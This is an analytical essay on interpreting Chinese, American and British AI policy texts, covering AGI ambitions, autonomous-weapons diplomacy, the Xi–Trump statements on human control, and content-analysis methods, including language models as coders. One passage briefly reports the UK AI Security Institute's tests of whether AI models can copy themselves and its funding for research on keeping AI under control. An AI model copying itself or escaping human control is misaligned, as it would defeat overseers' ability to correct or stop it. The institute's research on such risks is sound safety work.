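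Premier Li Qiang announced the AI Plus initiative, a campaign to use AI across the economy, in March 2024. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan still called it "more like a policy meme" than a plan because it didn't give ministries specific duties. But Liaoning province had already promised to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The State Council issued a formal plan in August 2025. According to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), the initiative aims to integrate AI into 90 per cent of China's economy by 2030. Outsiders can check this target only if officials define integration, since a hotel that uses a chatbot to answer guests might count.

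The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, made AI Plus a national priority until 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, counted 30. Both counts show that AI has become more important to the planners, but not what they want from it.

The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, in EUCLERA's English translation, calls for national computing clusters, cheaper computing for small companies, and hardware and software that China controls. It also calls for using "high-value application scenarios" to improve models. The head of the National Development and Reform Commission cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

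The plan also contains a surprising amount on safety, including risk management throughout an AI system's life. But *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the only specific risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The plan repeatedly addresses unemployment, with proposals to monitor AI's effects on jobs, retrain workers and help people find work. A government worried about social stability would choose these subjects, but a five-year plan is mainly an economic document, so it might not mention catastrophic risks even if the government feared them.

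Readers disagree about the plan's tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued", while Chorzempa noticed repeated calls to "accelerate" and military metaphors such as storming "heavily fortified positions". The text supports both impressions, because the planners want AI everywhere but want it developed in an orderly way.

The financial evidence is less ambiguous. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reported in the DigiChina collection that loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some major banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 per cent. One estimate put state-led investment in semiconductors at more than $150 billion in the decade to 2024. These sums are strong evidence of industrial intent, but not of indifference to safety, because testing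 models is far cheaper than building chip factories.

### Is China racing to AGI?

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". This claim about China's intent implied that American restraint would be dangerous.

The Commission's report offered little evidence that China was trying to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that AGI appears only in the passages recommending an American programme. The evidence on China concerned chips, cloud computing, subsidies, military uses of AI and the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. A government could want all of these without trying to build a machine that surpasses people at every task.

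Lovely argued that the targets in China's 2017 AI plan suggested ordinary industrial growth. The plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which he converted to about $190 billion. At the exchange rate in the Commission's report, the correct figure is about $138 billion. This strengthens his argument, because it is less than the $155 billion that the data company Statista projected for China's AI market in 2030.

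Some of the Commission's other evidence also counts against a Manhattan Project. The Commission reported that about 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models, and that Baidu's chief executive thought this wasted computing power. A government in an all-out race would probably have concentrated its scarce chips in a few laboratories. However, Lovely didn't claim to have shown that China wasn't racing, and a secret programme would not appear in a published plan.

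The five-year plan of 2026 has since provided some evidence that the Chinese government is interested in AGI. It calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Concordia's newsletter translates this phrase as "AGI development" and describes it as the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention in 2023. A separate list of research projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" alongside deep-sea and space exploration. The wording is cautious and gives no date, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI.

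In *Two Loops*, a paper from the Commission's own staff, Luong (2026) writes that AGI refers to rivalling human cognition, while Chinese officials use "general AI" for broadly capable systems that serve goals such as higher factory productivity. The 2024 recommendation did not make this distinction. She describes the Chinese strategy as a bet on "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than a single breakthrough. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also concluded that the five-year plan puts broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier.

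At a congressional hearing on 16 April 2026, Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal, while Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, said that China had "grand ambitions to overtake the United States by 2030". These claims are compatible, because China could try to overtake the United States in the use of AI without aiming for AGI.

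Spending seems to support Chan's view. Luong cites estimates that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion, although another estimate for China was $98 billion. The largest American training run she lists used about 33 times as much computing as the largest Chinese one. But Luong leaves open whether China prefers its strategy or has adapted to a shortage of chips.

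How China distributes its chips is more informative, since a government that wanted AGI but was short of chips could still give most of those it had to its best laboratory. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also in the DigiChina collection, describes a plan to pool computing power across the country and send work to underused data centres. This suits a government that wants many companies to use AI. Planners have also asked for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. If Beijing built one and reserved it for a single laboratory, the case that China is racing to build AGI would become much stronger.

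The Chinese government is probably not racing to AGI now, but that could change. Lovely's article describes a 2024 visit by the physicist Steve Hsu, who has long warned about Chinese technology. Hsu found no interest in a race, partly because people were confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough. If leaders share this confidence, they might start racing if they lost it. Xiao Qian noticed heads of Chinese laboratories talking about an AGI era, but the laboratories may have different goals from the government, so this talk is weak evidence of what the State Council wants.

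The Commission's priorities have changed too. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that the Commission's top recommendation in 2025 was a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. The second, on the race in advanced technologies, was in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the Commission had stopped recommending the AGI programme or moved that recommendation into the annex.

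### The same reading in Washington and London

America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", would fail most tests that American analysts apply to Chinese plans. Chorzempa found that both countries' plans treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, call for faster development and support open models despite the safety risks. He saw the main difference in the role of the state, as Washington wants to remove regulations while Beijing wants to direct investment.

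The American plan also covers the content of AI output. It told agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias", and President Trump signed an order to that effect the same day. It also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks. A Chinese analyst using Colville's method could conclude that Washington also counts political conformity as a mark of trustworthy AI. The comparison is limited, because the American condition applies only to sales to the federal government and leaves companies free to offer the public any chatbot they like.

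The new wording came with mixed changes in practice. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after its first director left in February. The Action Plan gave the centre more work, including tests for Chinese propaganda, but no money for it. A reader who relied on the new name alone would have expected the testing to stop, and relying on the list of tasks alone would have led them to overestimate what the centre could afford to do.

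Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. On the same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so it was also pursuing growth.

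The institute's conduct suggests that it remained concerned about AI escaping human control after its name changed, though many readers took the new name as a retreat from that concern. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, stayed. In April 2025 it published a set of tests for whether AI models could copy themselves, and in July it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The government had instead given up the work on bias, as Kyle said when he announced the name.

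## What can be read from statements about military AI?

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some of its tests, so outsiders could compare its new name with its work. Armies seldom allow such comparisons because they keep weapons programmes secret. Even someone who has examined a weapon may not be able to tell whether its owner is keeping a promise about autonomy. A drone that waits for an operator to approve each strike can look the same as one that doesn't, because the difference is in the software, which an army could change after an inspection.

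Governments also have military reasons to be vague. A government that doesn't say how autonomous its weapons are keeps its rivals uncertain and its own options open. It may want to look humane to humanitarian groups and formidable to its enemies, so an analyst often can't tell whether it would overstate or understate that autonomy.

### China's five conditions

For more than a decade, governments have met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

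In December 2016, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to a CCW conference supported a legally binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. On 13 April 2018, Chinese delegates said they wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to campaigners, the delegates stressed that the ban would cover use only. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) pointed out that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day.

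A few days earlier, China had submitted a paper that defined the weapons by five characteristics:

- lethality
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions or targets
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected

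Four years later, China reused the list for a different purpose. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes that states ban "unacceptable" weapons, which have all five characteristics, and regulate "acceptable" ones, each in its own way. An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous if people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war.

Few weapons would meet all five conditions. Israel's Harpy, a drone that China bought in the 1990s, searches for radar signals and dives at their source without human approval. But it attacks only radars and doesn't learn, so it fails two of the conditions. An engineer could exempt a far more dangerous weapon by adding an off switch. The UN expert group's draft definition, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is much wider. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention,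 which would include the Harpy.

The Chinese categories also leave a gap. A weapon that attacks only tanks but can't be recalled fits neither category. It isn't unacceptable, because it discriminates between targets, and it isn't acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. The paper doesn't mention what states should do about such a weapon.

### Legal caution or a deliberate loophole?

Kania thought that a ban on these terms could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise every autonomous weapon outside the definition. China would give up very little, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks and a weapon that can't be stopped also endangers the side that uses it.

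Chinese military writing strengthens the suspicion. The People's Liberation Army's (PLA) 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. The definition doesn't require the weapon to be unstoppable or indiscriminate, so China's officers had a much wider concept available than the one its diplomats used. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Kania added that the PLA has traditionally approached international law as "legal warfare", a way to restrict an opponent.

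The case for legal caution is stronger than this suggests. China's model for a treaty is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans their use and transfer but not their development. A ban limited to use would follow that precedent. The 2022 paper also justifies a narrow definition on the grounds that the technology has civilian uses and a broader discussion would produce more disagreement. Chinese delegates interviewed for an article in the Chinese Journal of International Politics, quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, did not consider the definition narrow, given how fast the technology was advancing.

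The PLA may not want fully autonomous weapons. Kania doubted that it would use them, because its commanders value centralised control and hesitate to give even their human subordinates much freedom. If so, China gives up little by taking its position, whatever its diplomats intended.

Both readings could be right, since a lawyer's cautious draft can leave room that a general welcomes. Kania wrote in 2018 and the dictionary is older, so neither is a good guide to what the PLA plans now. The best evidence for a loophole is that China kept all five conditions in 2022, after four years of debate in which it could have dropped one.

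On 30 May 2026 Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, said that China opposed the development and use of lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control, according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*. This is wider than the 2018 position because it covers development and replaces five conditions with one. But Meng was answering questions at a conference, and the wording would be better evidence in a paper submitted to the CCW.

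China's formal statements have become more cautious about a treaty. In October 2025 the Chinese Foreign Ministry supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and Meng repeated the qualification. China has never specified these conditions, so it can keep saying indefinitely that they are not yet mature. In November 2025, China's *Working paper* (2025) called for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" but not for a binding instrument. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chinese delegate asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for further work.

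### What the American texts permit

The main American rules are public, and officers have to follow them. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, although readers often interpret it that way. It allows the department to build weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before they enter service. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

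Much like China's five conditions, the word "appropriate" lets the US government say that humans matter without excluding any particular weapon. The directive is still better evidence of intent than the Chinese paper, because it covers development as well as use and imposes a review that can delay the department's own projects. The PLA has no comparable public directive, though it may have a secret one. However, new defence leaders can easily rewrite the American directive without asking Congress.

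In February 2023, the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American text meant for foreign governments. More than 50 countries endorsed it, but China did not. It asks states to conduct legal reviews of weapons, train the people who use them, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it is not legally binding. The first version also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed in November 2023 did not. The United States evidently dropped the most specific limit as it gathered support, although the deletion doesn't show which government objected.

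Since 2025 American diplomats have resisted similar language at the United Nations. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the two countries opposed two resolutions calling for more international scrutiny of military AI. In September 2026 the expert group in Geneva agreed on a report setting out possible elements of an international instrument. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened the report by insisting on late changes. The final text omits design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine had reported that the American and Russian delegations also removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike.

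In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI under which its systems should be "traceable" and "reliable". The dispute in Geneva is therefore much better evidence that Washington doesn't want other countries to be able to hold it to those standards than that American officers want unreliable weapons.

The United States opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons before the current administration took office. In December 2024, while Joe Biden was president, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons that did not call for treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) attributes the omission to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States. An analyst who read only the Political Declaration could easily have missed that opposition.

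### Two agreements between presidents

When Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, both governments included the commitment in their published accounts. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed a broader agreement on military decisions in a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, but that agreement has no such record. Rediff (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting only that Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

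Bessent also described the agreement in three ways during the interview, as The Straits Times reported, and they don't mean the same thing. Suppose that a general orders an attack by a swarm of drones, which then choose their own targets:

| Wording | Who reported it | Does it forbid the swarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, 2024 | No, unless the drones carry nuclear weapons |
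| Humans are always involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | Bessent, 2026 | Probably |
| AI may not be autonomous "for major military actions" | Bessent, 2026 | It depends on what counts as major |
| No "major military operation" starts without a human being involved | Bessent, 2026 | No, because the general started it |
| AI remains under human control | Xinhua, 2026 | It depends on what counts as control |

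People choose their words loosely in interviews, so Bessent may not have noticed the differences, though lawyers and generals would immediately. Without an agreed text, neither government can show which version, if any, Xi accepted.

Bessent had a reason to make the conversation sound significant, since he presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The Chinese account could have left out an agreement that Xi did make, perhaps because the PLA had not approved any wording. To use invented figures, suppose that Bessent would make his claim 90 per cent of the time if Xi had accepted a specific commitment, and 30 per cent of the time if Xi had only talked about human control in general. His claim then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the Chinese account would mention no commitment 40 per cent of the time when Xi had made one, and 95 per cent of the time when he had not, the omission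 has a ratio of 0.42. The two nearly cancel out, giving a combined ratio of about 1.3, which would raise an analyst's estimate that Xi made a specific commitment from 50 per cent to 56.

RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, reports that American delegates in Geneva said Xi and Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The delegates said this at a conference that China was attending, where making a false claim is riskier than on television. But they said only that the two leaders had discussed the issue, which is weaker than saying they had agreed on it.

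Even if Bessent was right, Xi may have conceded nothing. A Chinese defence spokesperson had said in March that relevant weapon systems must stay under human control, and Meng said in May that the final decision must remain in human hands. The American directive would also satisfy the weakest of Bessent's three versions. Both presidents could therefore have agreed to that version without changing any weapon.

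The 2024 statement is a better record because each government published it and either can quote it to the other. Officials in both countries can also cite it when they argue with their own armed forces. Like the Soviet Union's pledges on arms, it could still prove false.

A vote the following year offers some evidence of how each government treats the principle. According to the United Nations, nine countries, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France, voted in December 2025 against a General Assembly text demanding human control of nuclear command systems. China did not vote against it. China did oppose another nuclear text at that session, on a roadmap to disarmament, so its decision not to oppose this one is modest evidence that it can accept the 2024 commitment. The American vote doesn't prove that the United States rejects that commitment. The United States, Britain and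 France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, and they may have objected to the General Assembly setting the terms.

### The Geneva decision

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 had to decide whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate rules that would prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia held up the agenda by objecting to observers taking part.

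Governments reached a compromise early on 21 November. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The expert group will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that the governments had not agreed in advance to ban any category of weapon. After more than ten years, moving from asking whether to write rules to writing them is real progress. But a state that intends to accept no limits could join the work as easily as one that wants a treaty.

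The consensus rule makes positions in Geneva hard to interpret. When one country blocks a proposal, others that dislike it can stay silent and look flexible. A diplomat quoted in Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* said that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, responded to talk of Russian obstruction by saying "nobody's innocent". The Guardian's account, as RBC-Ukraine relays it, supports him, listing Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

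The same account lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. This is weak evidence that China would accept one, because its government knew that Russia and the United States were blocking it.

Votes in the General Assembly are more revealing, since no country can block a resolution there and each must vote publicly. In October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was one of nine that abstained. A vote in favour would not have bound China, and it would have pleased many of the developing countries whose support China seeks. Its abstention suggests that it values its freedom of action. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*,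 called China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

The abstention is weaker evidence of China's view on binding rules in particular. China also abstained in 2023, according to the United Nations, when the resolution was little more than a request for a report on the subject. China has long said that the CCW is the right place for these discussions, and it may object more to the General Assembly's involvement than to a treaty.

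American opposition to negotiations is easier to interpret. The United States voted against them even though this drew criticism and put it alongside Russia and North Korea. It had also resisted a negotiating mandate under Biden, so the position has outlasted a change of president and is a better guide to what the United States will do in Geneva than Bessent's interview.

Willingness to sign a binding text would be weak evidence of restraint. During the conference, the news agency AFP saw a draft of a protocol that would mostly restate the existing laws of war. A government could ratify that protocol and keep every weapon it has, while the Pentagon's directive can stop an American project even though no treaty requires the directive. China's view of such a treaty should become clearer by the end of 2028, when the expert group is due to recommend a legal form and Chinese delegates will have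 to say whether the conditions are mature.

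## Can coding many documents correct a reader's bias?

A reader can quote Bessent's interview to argue that the United States will restrain its military AI, or its vote in the General Assembly to argue the opposite. Social scientists use content analysis to limit such selective quotation. They decide in advance which texts to read and how to classify them, then classify all of them, including those that don't suit the argument. American analysts used similar methods on German propaganda during the Second World War.

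*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) quotes the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, who describes the goal of coding as "replicable and valid inferences" from texts. A result is replicable if other readers who follow the same rules would reach it, and valid if it measures what the researcher meant to measure. A keyword count is easy to replicate if the counting rule is written down, but it often isn't valid. The lack of a written rule may be why two analysts got such different counts of "AI" in China's 2026 five-year plan.

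### From a pile of texts to a number

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Chinese officials have talked more about catastrophic risk from AI since 2023. She would work in five steps:

1. Define the body of texts. She might take every document on AI that a fixed list of party and state bodies published in Chinese between two dates. If she took her documents from a newsletter about AI safety, she would find a lot of safety.
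2. Write a codebook, the rules for classifying each passage. It has to settle, for example, whether *shikong* counts when it refers to weapons knowledge getting out of control, and whether a set phrase counts each time an official repeats it.
3. Code blind. At least two people classify the same passages without seeing each other's answers and, if possible, without knowing who wrote a passage or when.
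4. Measure how well the coders agree, and rewrite the codebook if they don't.
5. Compare the results over time, or between one body and another.

The usual measure in the fourth step is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example, two coders read 100 paragraphs and mark those that mention catastrophic risk.

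| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 6 | 4 |
| First coder: no | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92 paragraphs, so the observed agreement is 0.92. Each says yes to 10 per cent of them. If they had marked paragraphs at random at that rate, they would both have said yes to 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) and no to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

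The 92 per cent agreement looks much better than the kappa of 0.56 because most paragraphs don't mention catastrophe, and coders easily agree about those. If each coder had said yes to half of the paragraphs, 92 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two AI models classified about 62,000 chatbot responses and agreed on 97 per cent of them, yet kappa was only 0.60 because the category of interest made up about 5 per cent. Catastrophic risk is similarly rare in official texts, so a study of it should report both percentage agreement and kappa.

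Coders often disagree because of flaws in the codebook. In *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), three specialists sorted paragraphs from Chinese central directives by whether they authorised something, forbade it, demanded it urgently, encouraged flexibility or stayed ambiguous. They coded about 500 paragraphs a week, compared their answers and tightened the rules. Over three rounds, their agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.86, measured by a version of kappa for more than two coders. But people who train together for three months can also learn to make the same mistake, which kappa would not detect.

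### Two comparisons of American and Chinese texts

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) is the most careful comparison of Chinese and American AI documents. In April 2024 the researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which they read in the original languages. They extracted 430 quotations and classified each with a codebook adapted from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI rules. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries' positions overlapped on each topic, and settled disagreements by discussion.

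Overlap was strong on two risks (unreliable systems and users' lack of information about them) and two approaches to governance (consulting many parties and using AI itself to improve safety). It was moderate on topics including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias and adversarial testing, and weak on privacy, liability and risk assessments.

The researchers left out international declarations, which spoil many lists of quotations, because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people. They also reported where similar words hid different ideas. For example, a Chinese state think tank tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, but filed this under "content security", next to gambling and pornography. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for an assessment of how much AI would add to a weapon-maker's abilities.

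The Chinese and American quotations come from different mixes of sources. Of the 241 Chinese quotations, 115 came from companies and 82 from state or party bodies, while 161 of the 189 American ones came from the executive branch, so the study partly compares Chinese companies with American officials. Many of the American quotations come from Biden's order, which Trump revoked before the paper appeared. Siddiqui and colleagues also chose not to measure agreement between coders, so a reader can't tell how often another team would have called an overlap "strong" instead of "moderate".

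They measured overlap in words, or at best in concepts, which can be far from overlap in intent. Both countries can define reliability in the same way without either being willing to give anything up for it. Their licensing and registration category has moderate overlap because both countries made some developers report to the government, but governments with quite different fears could have written the two rules. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, while the Chinese register covers services that could sway or mobilise the public.

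The overlap still had some practical value. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss keeping advanced AI from non-state actors, and in May 2026 Bessent gave that as the aim of the new dialogue. The topic outlasted the American order that supplied much of the evidence for it. This is only one success, though, and many people would have suggested the topic without coding any documents.

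For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched in Chinese for the usual term for AGI, then for related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and followed a similar procedure for American statements. They gave priority to officials and experts who advise them. They concluded that experts in both countries worry about AGI, an intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves itself), and systems that escape human control.

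Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were bound to find agreement that such risks exist. A search for officials who dismissed the risks would have produced a different list from the same countries. They acknowledged this, describing their approach as "not meant to be systematic or comprehensive". This approach can show that some prominent people hold a view, which helps rebut claims that none do, but not how common the view is.

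The quotations also come from fewer independent sources than their number suggests. Four of the five Chinese quotations on international cooperation come from one document, the Global AI Governance Initiative. Of the seven Chinese quotations on safety, four are from academics and three are from a single TC260 technical document. Two of those three are about banned content. The third is the only quotation from a Chinese official body about extreme risk, and TC260 soon dropped that warning from its draft national standard. The compilation therefore measures how much the wording of selected speakers overlaps, and is even weaker evidence than the other study of what either government would do.

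### Predicting policy from the front page

Both studies relied on people to decide what a passage meant. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) avoided this by using which articles the editors of People's Daily put on the front page, a fact that needs no interpretation. Party leaders supervise the newspaper closely and use it partly to prepare the public for their plans. A change in what reaches the front page might therefore come before a change in policy.

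Chan and Zhong's Policy Change Index covers 1951 to early 2019 and uses 1.9 million articles. For each quarter, they train a machine-learning model on articles from the previous five years to predict which ones made the front page. They set aside a fifth of those articles to test the model, then test it again on articles from the new quarter. If editors still have the same priorities, the model should perform about equally well on both tests.

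They score the model with a measure called F1. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because only 12 per cent of articles were on the front page and a model that always answered "inside page" would be right 88 per cent of the time. F1 combines the share of the model's front-page guesses that were correct with the share of real front-page articles that it found. The index is the size of the change:

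index = | F1 on the previous five years − F1 on the new quarter |

If F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.55, for example, the index would be 0.20. The index is an absolute value, so a rise in F1 counts as much as a fall. F1 fell in early 2004 because articles on rural support and welfare unexpectedly reached the front page after years of market reform. It rose in early 1993. The front page had been hard to predict because reformers and conservatives were fighting over policy, but then the reformers' subjects began to appear there consistently.

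The index also jumped before the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the economic reforms of 1978. It did not jump before the Cultural Revolution in 1966, which Mao began as a covert move against his opponents, or before the 2008 stimulus, which was a response to a sudden financial crisis. Nor did it jump before or during the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests and the pause in reform that followed. On 4 June 1989, People's Daily ran only one article on the crackdown, of just over a hundred words.

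These successes are weaker evidence than real forecasts would be. Chan and Zhong compared the index with events that historians had already judged important, and counted a jump as a success if it came before the event. The jump of early 2004 came more than a year and a half before the slogan that marked the new policy, and allowing that much time makes some successes likely by luck. The model also represented words using software trained on the newspaper up to 2017, so its prediction of 1958 was made with some information from later decades.

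The index's makers made one forecast before the event. The index jumped in early 2019, during trade talks with the United States, and they judged from the front-page articles that China was unlikely to make major concessions. Zhong (2024) notes in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* that the talks collapsed two weeks later. This is some evidence for the method, though deadlock was not a very surprising outcome.

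For AI, the index's failures matter more than its successes. The index works when the party needs the public or local officials to help with a policy, as with the campaign to spread AI through the economy. It would miss a secret programme to build AGI or a private concession to Washington, because neither would give editors a reason to change the front page.

### Language models as coders

Reading thousands of documents used to require a large team. Researchers now give the codebook to a language model, which codes many political texts about as well as a person does. Nakamura and colleagues repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three doctoral students. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their agreement with one another averaged 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. All but the oldest model agreed with the students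 at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' agreement averaged only 0.28 and those models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44, so a model could match the students on these tasks and still be unreliable.

Other studies suggest the same. In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026), human coders of Croatian parliamentary speeches agreed with one another at 0.59 to 0.68 and with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.60 to 0.64. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* that models locate policy positions in political texts better than experts do.

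Official Chinese has been harder to code. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to separate orders from prohibitions and neutral text, its kappa with the experts was 0.62. After they trained it on the experts' answers, its kappa rose to 0.84. Its remaining mistakes would mislead someone looking for intent, because it confused paragraphs in which the centre encouraged local officials to be flexible with paragraphs in which the centre was hedging.

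Detecting a change of policy is harder still. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) gave models 1,000 pairs of Chinese directives and asked whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one, or concerned something else. Two experts agreed at a kappa of 0.53. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other leading models of 2025 scored below 0.30, while a small model trained on expert answers reached 0.52. The leading models tested were over a year old by December 2026, and newer ones may do better.

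The task is difficult partly because officials may call a restriction an "optimisation" or bury a repeal in a routine list of old documents. When China abandoned its zero-COVID policy in 2022, it justified the change in terms of growth and social stability instead of public health. The models were also easy to bias, so a researcher who writes an expectation into the instructions may get results that reflect it. When one version of the instructions stated that about 90 per cent of the pairs shared a topic, all four models marked at least 95 per cent as related.

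Chang and colleagues then applied their trained model to Chinese AI policy. In directives issued under Xi Jinping, it found 1,147 cases of a later directive broadening an earlier one, 86 of narrowing and 18 of reversal. Their codebook counts stricter requirements as broadening and relaxed ones as narrowing, so a tougher rule for chatbots and a larger subsidy for chips would both be among the 1,147. The figures therefore can't show whether control tightened, though Chang and colleagues take them as evidence against the common picture of steadily tightening control. They do show that later directives mostly added to earlier AI policy and rarely narrowed or reversed it openly.

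Disagreement between models can be useful, because Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree most about the texts that people also disagree about. They suggest sending those texts to human readers, improving the codebook, and reporting a range for whatever stays ambiguous. If 30 of 200 statements in one year clearly mention catastrophic risk and another 20 might, the share is between 15 and 25 per cent. If the next year's range is 22 to 30 per cent, the researcher can't yet say that the share has risen.

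### Coding for commitments

A good count can show that a government has begun to emphasise a subject, and roughly when, but not that the government means what it says. Even when coders agree perfectly that a sentence mentions loss of control, they agree only on what the sentence says. Reading more documents doesn't help, because they don't show how often a government with other intentions would say the same.

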